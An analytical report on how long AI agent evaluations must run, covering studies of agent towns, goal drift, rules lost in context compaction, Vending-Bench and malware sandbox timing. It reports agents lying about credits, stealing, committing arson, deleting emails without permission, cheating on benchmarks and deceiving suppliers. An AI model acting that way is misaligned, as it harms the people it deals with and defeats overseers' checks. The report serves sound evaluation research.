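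The Claude town also changed, though much less. The classifier flagged nothing there for the first nine dates, but had flagged 29 actions by the end. Akkil and colleagues checked the flagged actions against the town's credit records. In 18 cases, an agent had begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. The other 11 came from experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react. The 29 flags came from about six episodes, but a nine-day test would have missed all of them.

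When an agent first misbehaves can depend on what happens around it. Kade, a Claude agent in the mixed town, committed no violations until day 10. Then, after a Gemini agent had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice. The Kade in the Claude-only town never did any of these things. If the arsonist had started earlier, Kade's first violation might have come earlier too, so we can't infer much from day 10 about how long a Claude agent will generally behave well.

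Crime in the mixed town eventually leveled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behavior may have reached saturation or that the agents may have begun to restrain one another. According to the company's own account, crime leveled off when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler explanation. Because the dead agents could no longer commit crimes, the flat curve does not show that the survivors became more peaceful.

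The researchers ran each configuration "several times", though the exact number is unclear. The broad outcome was the same each time, but the published figures come from one representative run per town. Without the onset times from the other runs, we cannot tell whether the first deception in a Claude town typically comes on the tenth day or the second. We also cannot count ten agents in a town as ten independent runs, because they react to one another.

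The same limit applies to the paper's suggestion that early observations could predict the final outcome. The towns diverged within the first week, but the researchers labeled the outcomes after the runs had ended, and five towns are far too few to test a forecast. Emergence AI also argues that agent societies hit tipping points instead of declining gradually. The Gemini town is a clear exception, since its crimes accumulated almost steadily to the end.

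The environment also encouraged trouble. The agents needed influence, and their instructions listed punching and intimidation as ways to gain it, but also called physical violence criminal. The instructions told the "conflict mediator" to manufacture conflict and the intelligence specialist to take what it could. All five towns shared these instructions, so the differences between them still suggest that the model matters. The onset times would probably change in a calmer setting, and arson requires a tool that an invoice agent doesn't have.

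Emergence AI has a commercial interest in how people read the results because, according to Verdict, it builds autonomous agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. The company ends its account by calling for formally verified safety architectures, a conclusion that Angelo (2026) repeated in Fortune in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. The experiment did not test such an architecture, so it cannot show that one would have prevented the failures. The company also counts 352 crimes in the mixed town, whereas the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations. Akkil and colleagues are releasing the prompts and logs, which would let outsiders check the counts and the timing.

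### Newer models and longer runs

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and a model's successor may fail at different times as well as at a different rate. Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs in detail, and in 93 of them the first unsafe act came in the first two turns. It came that early in nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of ten with the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The two sets of runs involved different kinds of risk, so they do not establish that newer models fail later.

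There is still reason to expect such a shift, because developers can most easily fix the failures their tests reveal, and short tests reveal early failures. Suppose a new version of Llama 3.1 8B lost its early peak in the marshmallow task but kept its late one. A five-step test would give it a perfect score. The new version would be better, but the test would exaggerate the improvement.

An onset time from one kind of run is also hard to apply to another. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town. If it worked at an even pace, its first violation came after roughly 2,700 of them, far more than the 20 steps of the marshmallow task or the eight challenges in a conversation. But an action in the town might be a wave to a neighbor, while a turn in a conversation might directly challenge the model's answer, so 2,700 actions don't translate into any particular number of turns.

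Even the late peak in the marshmallow task does not show when to expect a peak in a longer run, because the model always knew when the run would end. At each step, it read a message such as "Minute 1 of 20 has passed". The rise at minute 14 could depend on the 14 minutes elapsed, the six remaining, or the 70 percent of the run completed. In a run with an announced length of 100 minutes, these explanations would predict a rise at minute 14, 94 or 70, respectively. Bogdanov and colleagues tested only one length, so we cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. If an agent's work has no announced end, only the first explanation would predict a late peak.

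## Chance errors, drift and lost instructions

Long runs can fail more often than short ones even if the agent has no clock and never changes. Suppose the invoice agent closes a month's accounts in 20 stages and gets each stage right 98 percent of the time, whatever happened before. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.98^20, or 67 percent. With 35 stages, the chance falls below one half.

If long runs fail only because chance errors compound in this way, short tests can replace them, because a tester can measure each stage separately and multiply the success rates. But an agent may also drift gradually from its instructions as its history grows, or lose an instruction when the scaffold shortens that history. Short tests from a fresh start miss both problems, so a tester needs to know how much of the failure rate compounding explains.

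### Predicted and actual success

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to find out. The tester divides the job into stages with clear pass conditions and starts the agent at each stage from a prepared checkpoint, with all the earlier stages already done correctly. Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives a predicted success rate for the whole job. The same agent, with the same tools and instructions, then does the whole job in one run, and the tester records how often it succeeds. The horizon residual compares the two rates:

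ln(predicted success / actual success).

If the prediction is 67 percent and the agent completes 50 percent of the full runs, the residual is ln(0.67/0.50), or about 0.29. A residual of zero means compounding predicts the result correctly. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it corrected its own mistakes.

Distinguishing 0.29 from zero takes a fairly large sample. With 100 trials of every stage and 100 full runs, Peng and colleagues' approximation gives a 95 percent interval of 0.06 to 0.52, which just excludes zero. With only 20 full runs, the interval is −0.17 to 0.74, so compounding alone could explain the result. Peng and colleagues warn that even these intervals are too narrow if the short trials and the full runs use the same tasks.

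Evaluators can also split the residual by stage, comparing each stage's success rate from a checkpoint with its rate in full runs that reached it. A residual of 0.29 could come from one stage where success falls from 98 to 73 percent, or from ten stages where it falls from 98 to 95 percent in each. But the stage where the gap appears may not be the one that caused it. If the agent files a bill under the wrong supplier in stage 3, the error may not show up until stage 18, when the accounts fail to balance.

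A positive residual does not prove that a long history made the agent worse. A checkpoint can make a stage easier by revealing what to do next, which the agent would have to work out for itself in a full run. The short trials may also allow more time and more retries in total. Grading errors can be larger than the effect. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which reviewers disagreed with purpose-written checks in 1.4 percent of cases and with tests inherited from the original software projects in 32.4 percent. To test whether history is responsible, they suggest repeating the full job with periodic context resets and everything else unchanged.

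No reviewed study carries out the whole procedure, but some come close. ChainSWE, a benchmark of linked software repairs, compares agents that start each repair from correct code with agents that must build on their own earlier changes. Accuracy per bug was 58.9 percent when agents started from correct code and 36.5 percent when they built on their own changes. Of 663 later failures in the linked runs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems fixed when they started from correct code. Compounding chance errors cannot explain this gap, because the comparison is bug by bug. Flawed earlier code is a likely cause, and a tester who always supplies correct code would never see its effect.

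### More steps or more text?

As a run gets longer, the agent takes more steps and has more text to read. Chen and colleagues point out that these are independent, since a scaffold can keep the context short over many steps by summarizing as it goes. A tester can check for failures caused by the amount of text by loading a long text and asking for one step, but checking for failures caused by the number of steps requires the agent to take those steps.

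Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the two in a study of nine models and 10,664 runs. In three of its four kinds of task, the agent receives a series of operations, such as deposits and withdrawals, and must report the final result. Mittal gave the same operations in three ways:

- one per turn, with the full history in view
- one per turn, with only a short record of the current state and the most recent turns
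- all at once, in a single message

Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36 percent with the full history, about 50 percent with the shortened history, and about 33 percent with the single message. The difference between the full history and the single message was not statistically significant. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context.

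The evidence is weaker than that, because shortening the history also removed the agent's own earlier work, as Mittal acknowledges. The faster decline may therefore come from missing information. The result does show that cutting the history does not stop the decline. But in the other two conditions, the amount of text still grew with the number of operations, so their effects can't be separated. A cleaner test would add irrelevant text while keeping the number of operations fixed.

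The fourth task shows more clearly how far compounding goes. The agent must follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each one with a tool to find the next. If the chance of success per step were constant, the success rate for 16 steps would be the square of the rate for 8. The table gives this prediction for four of the models.

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps, predicted | 16 steps, actual |
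|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 4% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5-72B, the gap between 76 and 13 percent is a residual of about 1.8, far more than chance errors at a steady rate would produce. GPT-4o-mini fell even more abruptly, from a perfect score at 4 steps to 20 percent at 8. Judging from the percentages, each entry probably covers about 15 runs, so the smaller gap for DeepSeek-V3 could be luck. A tester who stopped at 4 steps would have had no warning about any of these models. All of them are old by the standards of late 2026.

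Across all four tasks, a constant chance of error per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal also reports that this chance, the hazard, rises during a run, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last. But Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from an error, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. With a steady 10 percent chance of a permanent error at each of 30 steps, accuracy would average 59 percent over the first ten steps and 7 percent over the last ten. Measuring the hazard requires leaving out the steps after the first error.

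Averaging reliability across tasks before projecting it to longer runs can also mislead. Mittal's average is 61 percent per step, which would give a 2 percent chance of completing 8 steps, but the paper's projection is 42 percent. That figure may be an average of separate projections for each model and task. For example, an agent that never fails on half its tasks and succeeds at 22 percent of steps on the other half also averages 61 percent per step, but it completes 8 steps about half the time.

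### How an agent's history can pull it off course

In some long runs, the agent makes no single identifiable error but gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated investment fund. In the harder experiments, the agent's real goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but its instructions told it to maximize profits first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase and measured how far the agent's later investments departed from its real goal.

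The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, even under pressure from simulated emails and news stories to pursue profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 steps. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree, and the drift grew with the length of the profit phase. They failed to sell the old stocks more often than they made forbidden purchases, so a tester who watched only for those purchases would have missed much of the drift.

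Arike and colleagues then tested two explanations for the drift. To test whether context length alone caused it, they replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. To test whether the agents were copying patterns in their own history, they kept the messages sent to the agents but replaced the agents' replies and tool calls with random strings. The more of these strings the history contained, the more the agents departed from the goal afterward.

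This design separates length from content more cleanly than Mittal's, because the filler adds text without removing anything the agent needs. The results suggest that an agent can treat its past actions as examples to keep following. Still, copying nonsense is different from continuing to chase profits, and most correlations between the two kinds of failure were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call this result "only suggestive", though they later describe pattern-matching as the primary mechanism.

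Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better when they start from a clean history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran seven newer models and model variants, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through 30 steps of the same simulation. This time the goal was profit, and the messages argued for protecting the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted, but none of the newer models did, apart from minor fluctuations.

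The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let each newer model continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a longer experiment in which the goal changed, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

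The drift score measures the whole portfolio, so a model that inherits the wrong stocks has a high score until it sells them. In the longer experiment, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. This is a failure, since the instructions told them to use the entire budget, but it is milder than adopting a new goal. The main handover relied on a single GPT-4o mini history, and a different history might have been easier or harder to recover from.

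In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank patients by insurance status, most models recovered fully after taking over. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but did not test this explanation.

### Starting a test in the middle

These handovers also give testers a way to save time. The newer models showed no drift in 30 steps from a clean start, but some drifted within 10 steps of receiving a bad history. An agent might need days to build such a history, but a tester who already has one can load it in a single input and watch the next few steps, which may take only minutes.

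Butler and Finelli's footnote describes putting a system into a state typical of one moment in its mission and testing it there. This is much easier with language models than with aircraft computers, because much of an agent's state is text, which is easy to copy. A tester could let the invoice agent work for 100 hours, save its transcript, notes and files every ten hours, and then start 50 short runs from each save. The tester would compare how often the agent skips the second approval in the hour after each save. If the rate rises from one save to the next, the hazard is growing with the agent's history.

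The 500 short runs would still share one history, so they would reveal more about that month of invoices than about months in general. Several long runs, each saved at fewer points, would give a better estimate. The tester must also restore everything the transcript refers to. If the transcript records forty paid bills but the bank account shows none, the test measures how the agent handles a contradiction.

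A pre-filled history shows what an agent does after that history, but not how often the history occurs. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 60 percent of runs that begin with a drifted history. If only 2 percent of its 30-day runs produce such a history, drift would lead to failure in about 1.2 percent of those runs. The best way to estimate the 2 percent is still to do the long runs that the tester hoped to avoid. If no agent has run for 700 hours, there is no real 700-hour history to load, though a tester can try to write one.

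Testing an agent on a bad history from another model is also realistic, because an upgraded invoice agent inherits its predecessor's notes, and agents that share a job may take over one another's half-finished work.

### Instructions lost in compaction

An agent can also break a rule because compaction has removed it from the context. The summary that replaces the history usually covers what the agent has done and what comes next, but it may leave out a rule stated once at the beginning.

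The relevant measure of test length is the number of compactions. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two common triggers: a context that has nearly reached its limit, and a fixed number of turns or tokens. Neither depends on clock time, so a busy agent may compact its context several times in a day and an idle one not at all. If the invoice agent fills its context every six hours of work, an eight-hour test includes one compaction, and 720 hours of work include about 120.

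Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how much a single compaction can change an agent's behavior. Each test session begins with a rule, for example that the agent may not email anyone outside the company. The agent then gets a series of harmless tasks, followed by a request that would break the rule. Software checks the agent's final action, for instance by looking at the address on the email. Chen tested seven models on nine scenarios of this kind, with three attempts at each combination.

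With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, models broke the rule in 30 percent of sessions, with rates from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When no rule was given, they did what it would have prohibited in 47 percent of sessions. After compaction, models were most likely to break the company's own rules, such as a spending limit or a required region for new software. Compaction made little difference for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

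The agent never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38 percent of the time when the summary left it out. The sessions that lost the rule may have been harder in some other way, so Chen also edited the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of sessions when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. The model also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length was not the cause at that scale, though it could be at the scale of a full context window.

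The model that writes the summary has more effect on violations than the model that acts on it. Agents working from GLM's summaries broke the rule in 7 to 13 percent of sessions, while those working from DeepSeek's did so in 33 to 93 percent. A tester who evaluates an agent with one summarizer and deploys it with another has therefore tested a different system. Compaction had no effect when the rule was in a system message that the scaffold always preserved, but it did when the rule came from a user, a memory file or a tool. Repeating the rule word for word after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero in the main test.

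Repeated compaction raised the violation rate from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds. If each round carried an independent 30 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in four rounds would be 76 percent. The risk per compaction may therefore be roughly steady, though the match could be accidental given how much the models differ. Chen's summaries were also very short. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23 to 88 percent.

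An experiment with longer histories gave a similar figure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for permission before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction, which came at 100,000 tokens. Afterward, when a message told it only to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with violations. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the violations only to 13, so its absence from the summary was not the only cause.

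### What compaction does over a long job

Both experiments set up a request that tests the missing rule soon after compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at real long jobs instead. In one, an agent must rebuild a computer program from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original. The first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules on average, rising to 1.93 by the 10th compaction and 2.65 by the 30th.

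Summaries lose rules steadily because each one builds on the one before. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that repeated compaction can therefore only discard more. A lost rule returns only if it also exists somewhere else, such as in a file the agent rereads or a new message from the user. Part of the measured rise may also reflect a changing mix of runs, because runs with frequent compactions count for more at the later points and the models differed greatly in how many rules their summaries lacked. Averaged over all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 of the three rules, and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51.

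An ordinary test score would not reveal the loss. When Salle and colleagues lowered the compaction threshold from 380,000 tokens to 160,000, the GPT models went from about one or two compactions per run to between 15 and 28, yet the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed. The agents could recover most of what they needed from the files they had written, but those files did not contain the rules.

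In these jobs, the cheating began before the first compaction, so losing the rule cannot explain why it started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even lead to the loss, since an agent that is already cheating may have little reason to write down the rule against it. On the SWE-Marathon benchmark, none of the 71 runs with compaction succeeded, compared with 8.9 percent of those without, but Peng and colleagues note that the runs that needed compaction may already have been in trouble.

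Because the behavior depends on the number of compactions, a tester can shorten the test by triggering them early. At the lower setting, ten compactions take about 1.6 million tokens of work instead of 3.8 million. However, early compactions are an easier test because shorter histories are easier to summarize. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of 10,000-token histories kept an instruction about 90 percent of the time in one set of tests, and that this share fell as the histories approached 100,000 tokens. If the invoice agent loses the approval rule during early compactions, the tester has already found the problem, but if it keeps the rule through ten of them, it may still lose it at the first full-sized one.

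### Breakdowns in a vending business

A full context is an obvious possible cause of failures in long runs, and *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), one of the earliest very long agent tests, checked for it. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine. It started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock, set prices and keep the machine filled. A run could last 2,000 messages, which took 5 to 10 hours and about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes.

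Every model failed in some runs. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived and could not restock the machine. It then declared the business closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to contact the FBI. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 simulated days and Claude 3.5 Haiku's after eight.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these breakdowns and the moment when the context window filled up, which they took as a sign that memory limits did not cause them. The finding is evidence against a sudden failure at that moment, but weaker evidence against gradual forgetting. Once the window was full, each new message pushed out an old one, so an agent could lose an important fact at any later time. Many of the breakdowns they describe began with an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a delivery date, from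 which the agent never recovered. That looks more like a chance error with lasting consequences than like drift, but five runs per model are too few to show how the risk of a breakdown changed over time.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, from six runs each. Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5.

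All three of the newer models also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An agent that rereads such a policy each morning could keep following it for the rest of the year, whatever first led to it. The final balance does not show when any of this began. An agent that priced its drinks badly all year could end with the same balance as one that ran the business well until October and then stopped ordering stock.

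## How long malware analysts run a suspect program

Malware analysts record when a program takes each action because they need to know how soon they can stop watching. The scorers of the vending benchmark don't record this. For two decades, analysts have run unknown programs, called samples, in a sandbox, an isolated machine where the program should do no harm to anyone else. Security companies process hundreds of thousands of samples a day. At 300,000 a day, running each sample for one more minute would keep about 208 more machines busy around the clock.

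A logic bomb is harmful code that stays inactive until some condition is met, such as the presence of a file. A time bomb is a logic bomb whose condition is a date or a delay. For example, the Michelangelo virus delivers its payload only on March 6.

### Thirty seconds to four minutes

Analysts have been running samples for two minutes since at least 2007, when the designers of an early sandbox wrote that this gave the most accurate results. They described no experiments to support this. In *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues reviewed 54 papers and found run lengths from 30 seconds to an hour. Half of the papers used either two minutes or five. Few gave a reason, and one group of researchers wrote that they had "arbitrarily defined" their five-minute window.

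Security companies don't publish how long they run a suspect program, so Küchler and colleagues measured it. They wrote a harmless program that contacted their server every ten seconds, then submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that shares files with many security companies, and to other online sandboxes. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it.

- 23 ran it once, for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes.
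- 5 ran it several times during the month, for 2 to 3 minutes each time.
- 4 shortened the program's pauses, so that its messages arrived in a burst, and stopped it after 2 to 3 minutes at most.

A program that did nothing for its first five minutes would therefore have looked harmless in at least 28 of the 32. Companies may watch suspicious programs for longer, but submitting a harmless program would not reveal this. *Open SESAME* (2023) reports that the security organization Shadowserver stops its automatic runs after 10 minutes but schedules another run for any sample that matches a known sign of malware.

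### What 100,000 programs did in 15 minutes

To find out what short runs miss, Küchler and colleagues ran 100,000 Windows programs, about 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. They collected the programs between November 2019 and May 2020 and ran each malicious one on the day it first appeared on VirusTotal, when the remote servers that malware often depends on were probably still working.

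The researchers counted system calls and basic blocks. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file. A basic block is a short stretch of instructions without branches, which the processor executes from beginning to end. Ransomware that encrypts 10,000 files makes many system calls but executes the same few blocks over and over, so a new block is better evidence of new behavior than another system call.

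The researchers recorded each run in an emulator, software that imitates a computer, and later replayed it to list the blocks, using the times from the original recording. If a program launched a file it had written to disk, the 15-minute limit restarted. When a program issued a sleep command, the emulator skipped the pause but noted its length, so the researchers could add the delay back into their results. Recording slowed the programs by a factor of 1.4 to 3.7, so two minutes in this emulator correspond to roughly 30 to 90 seconds in an ordinary sandbox, and the 15-minute limit to between 4 and 11 minutes.

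The researchers discarded about a tenth of the programs because they did too little to count as running properly. Of the remaining malware, 72 percent ended within two minutes, and about 15 percent was still running at the time limit. Across all programs, 97 percent of the code blocks that ever ran had run within the first minute and 98.7 percent within the first two, while the last five minutes added 0.2 percent.

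This pattern also holds for programs that ran for the full 15 minutes, so early exits do not explain it. These programs executed over 90 percent of their blocks in the first minute but kept making system calls at a steady rate to the end. Most were repeating the same operations. About 40 percent processed files the whole time, and 22 percent kept contacting remote servers.

Deliberate delays had little effect. About 14 percent of the malicious programs called a sleep function, but three-quarters of those paused for less than a minute. Only 3.1 percent of all the malicious programs slept for more than three minutes, and 2.3 percent for more than ten. Küchler and colleagues conclude that 2 to 3 percent of samples are likely to evade sandboxes completely if the sandboxes don't skip sleep calls. Some of the requested pauses were so long that the average was 33 days for each malicious program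 that requested any pause, and the total was 569 million minutes.

The 3 percent covers only sleep calls. Another 11 percent of the long-running malware spent its time waiting for some event inside the computer. Some of these programs were stalling, and others had a real reason to wait.

The researchers also tested whether longer runs make it easier to recognize malware. They trained a classifier on the system calls of 7,500 programs that had run for at least five minutes. Its score is the chance that it rates a random malicious program as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

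| Minute | Score using everything up to this minute | Score using this minute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| 2 | 0.967 | 0.910 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.965 | 0.914 |
| 5 | 0.965 | 0.910 |
| 10 | 0.966 | not reported |

Küchler and colleagues describe the first two minutes as the most accurate window. The differences in the middle column are too small to support a ranking, but longer runs clearly did not help.

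The way programs were labeled makes this result less reassuring. A program counted as malicious if at least five antivirus products flagged it, and as harmless if none ever had. The classifier therefore learned to treat any malicious program that hid its purpose from every product as harmless. A longer run that exposed such a program would have made the classifier's score worse.

### An hour of network traffic

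Ten years earlier, Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2011) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Sandnet*. They ran more than 104,000 samples for an hour each and analyzed the network traffic of the 45,651 that produced any. The samples made only 23.6 percent of the hour's network contacts in the first five minutes, counting each remote address once.

The table compares these results. Its figure for system calls is an estimate based on the steady rate of calls in programs that ran for the full 15 minutes.

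| What the analyst counts | Observation window | Longest run | Share seen in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code blocks executed | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 98.7% |
| System calls in long-running programs | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | about 13% |
| Remote addresses contacted | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 23.6% |
| Network connections started | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 6.1% |
| Samples that used no new network protocol later | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 95.2% |

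Both studies can be right because they count different behavior. A program that sends spam uses the same code for the first mail server as for the thousandth. An analyst who only needs to know whether the program sends spam can stop after a few minutes, but one who wants a list of every server it contacts needs the hour. The last row, also from Rossow and colleagues, is consistent with the first row. Few samples began a new kind of communication after five minutes, even though most of the addresses appeared after that point.

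Many of those later addresses were probably just further targets of the same scans. The 4,275 samples that used Windows file sharing contacted over 7 million addresses, mostly while scanning for other computers, whereas the 26,738 samples that used the web contacted about 37,000. If the 23.6 percent figure pools the addresses of all samples, it largely measures how far the scans had progressed.

Some late network contacts do matter. Rossow and colleagues found that 16.7 percent of the samples with network activity downloaded further programs, and they argue that what malware does after setting itself up is often more interesting than the setup. *Open SESAME* describes samples that looked up a single harmless domain early in the morning. Only late at night did they look up machine-generated domains, which malware can use to find its controllers. A five-minute run in the morning would have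 given an analyst nothing worth blocking. Küchler and colleagues recommend two-minute runs for classifying samples or writing a general report on their behavior, but accept that network studies may need longer runs.

A newer study, *The rhythm of execution* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measures something closer to what analysts want to learn by matching malware's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. According to a press release from Higher Education Press, *Optimizing sandbox execution time to improve cyber threat intelligence collection* (2026), the researchers analyzed 111,747 samples, obtained over 90 percent of the useful information within three minutes, and recommend runs of three to five minutes.

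To estimate what longer runs would add, the researchers used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They estimated the chance of learning something new at 9.2 percent after three minutes, 7.4 percent after five and 5.6 percent after ten.

This decline is quite slow, although the press release calls it rapid. Running a sample more than three times as long reduced the chance by only about 40 percent. All three figures lie close to a curve on which each tenfold increase in run length multiplies the chance by 0.39. If that curve continued far beyond the data, the chance would still be 2.7 percent after an hour and 0.7 percent after a day. For a company with 300,000 samples a day, 2.7 percent is about 8,000 programs with behavior not yet seen.

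### The code that never ran

The main objection to the two-minute rule is that the 98.7 percent figure measures what Küchler and colleagues call relative coverage. This is the number of blocks executed by a given time divided by the number executed by the end of the longest run. By definition, it reaches 100 percent when that run ends, even if much of the program's code never ran. Absolute coverage, which divides by all the code the researchers could find in the program, averaged only 21.6 percent and typically lay between 10 and 40 percent.

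Suppose a program has 10,000 blocks, of which 2,132 run in the first two minutes and 2,160 within 15 minutes. At minute two, its relative coverage is 98.7 percent (2,132 of 2,160) and its absolute coverage is 21.3 percent (2,132 of 10,000). If 500 of the blocks that didn't run are a time bomb set for next month, the relative coverage is still 98.7 percent, because it counts only blocks that ran within 15 minutes.

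A program that quits early can reach 100 percent relative coverage without doing any harm. Nearly 4,000 of the samples belonged to Blackmoon, a family of banking malware that injects code into certain other programs. None of those programs was running in the sandbox, so the malware soon quit, with a relative coverage of 100 percent. A time bomb that checked the date and quit would also reach 100 percent.

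Most of the unexecuted code is probably not malicious. The harmless programs also ran only 24 percent of their code, since any program contains code for errors that don't occur and options that nobody selects. But some of the unexecuted code matters. In *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) forced 308 malware samples to take branches they had skipped. This increased the amount of code analyzed by more than 10 percent in 151 samples, and in 43 the amount more than tripled.

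These branches depended on many things besides time, including files, network connections and commands from a controller. Still, 134 of the samples read the current time. That alone doesn't make a program a time bomb, but the Blaster worm was one, because it launched an attack meant to overload its target only after August 15. An analyst who started Blaster on January 1 and watched it for a week would see no sign of that attack. *Identifying dormant functionality in malware programs* (Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues, 2010) describes the same weakness of short sandbox runs.

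Even absolute coverage can be too high, because the researchers looked for code only in the program's memory at the end of the run. A component that the malware would have downloaded the following week does not count as missing.

Küchler and colleagues note that their percentages apply only to malware that ran properly in their sandbox, and that other sandboxes may record different events. They cannot rule out that some samples detected the sandbox and kept running without doing anything malicious. They expect the best run length to change as malware changes, and advise companies to adjust it regularly using recent samples.

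Later work has often repeated the number without mentioning these limits. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) cites the finding as evidence that little can be learned after two minutes. *MLRan* (2025), a dataset of ransomware behavior, calls two minutes sufficient in most cases but warns that ransomware may wait until the sandbox stops monitoring.

An analyst can run a sample again on another day or another machine instead of running it for longer. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studied 7.6 million executions of programs on 5.4 million ordinary computers during 2018. The same malware behaved differently on different computers and, to a lesser extent, in different weeks. One remote-control program at first wrote five library files and one executable to disk. In early April, more than two weeks after it last did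 so, it began writing seven more libraries and three new executables.

Avllazagaj and colleagues advise analysts to run each sample on at least three differently configured machines and to repeat the run after about three weeks. Extra machines revealed more than extra days, but repeating the run is still an easy precaution, since two short runs three weeks apart can expose a change that a single run of 15 minutes or even 15 hours would miss.

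### From malware to AI agents

The two-minute figure does not apply to AI agents. Short runs identify malware well partly because malware tends to do suspicious things early, such as copying itself or contacting a controller, and because analysts can compare it with many known samples. An invoice agent that will start skipping the second approval in its third week may do nothing suspicious before then. Testers also don't have thousands of similar agents whose later behavior they already know.

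Repetition is also a weaker reason to stop testing an agent. When long-running malware executes the same blocks for the tenth minute in a row, an analyst has fairly good reason to stop. The invoice agent uses the same payment tool in hour 300 as in hour 1. But the payment in hour 300 may lack an approval because the agent has since lost the rule or copied a mistake from its own notes, and a tester who counted only new kinds of action would miss the change.

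Absolute coverage has no counterpart for a language model, because a model has no list of code blocks to count, and nobody can say what share of its possible behavior a run has shown. The same fixed calculation produces every token, whether the agent is asking for an approval or skipping one, so the model's code coverage would be almost complete after the first reply. A tester can still check which parts of the scaffold's code have run, and a large unexecuted part would be worth reading.

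Measuring coverage relative to the longest run does carry over to AI evaluations. A tester can record when each kind of failure first appears in a 100-hour run. If a new kind appears in hour 95, the run was probably too short. Shorter runs may be enough to find the recorded failures if the last new kind appeared in hour 5, but the tester still doesn't know what would appear after hour 100. The tester should therefore publish the length of the longest run next to any coverage percentage.

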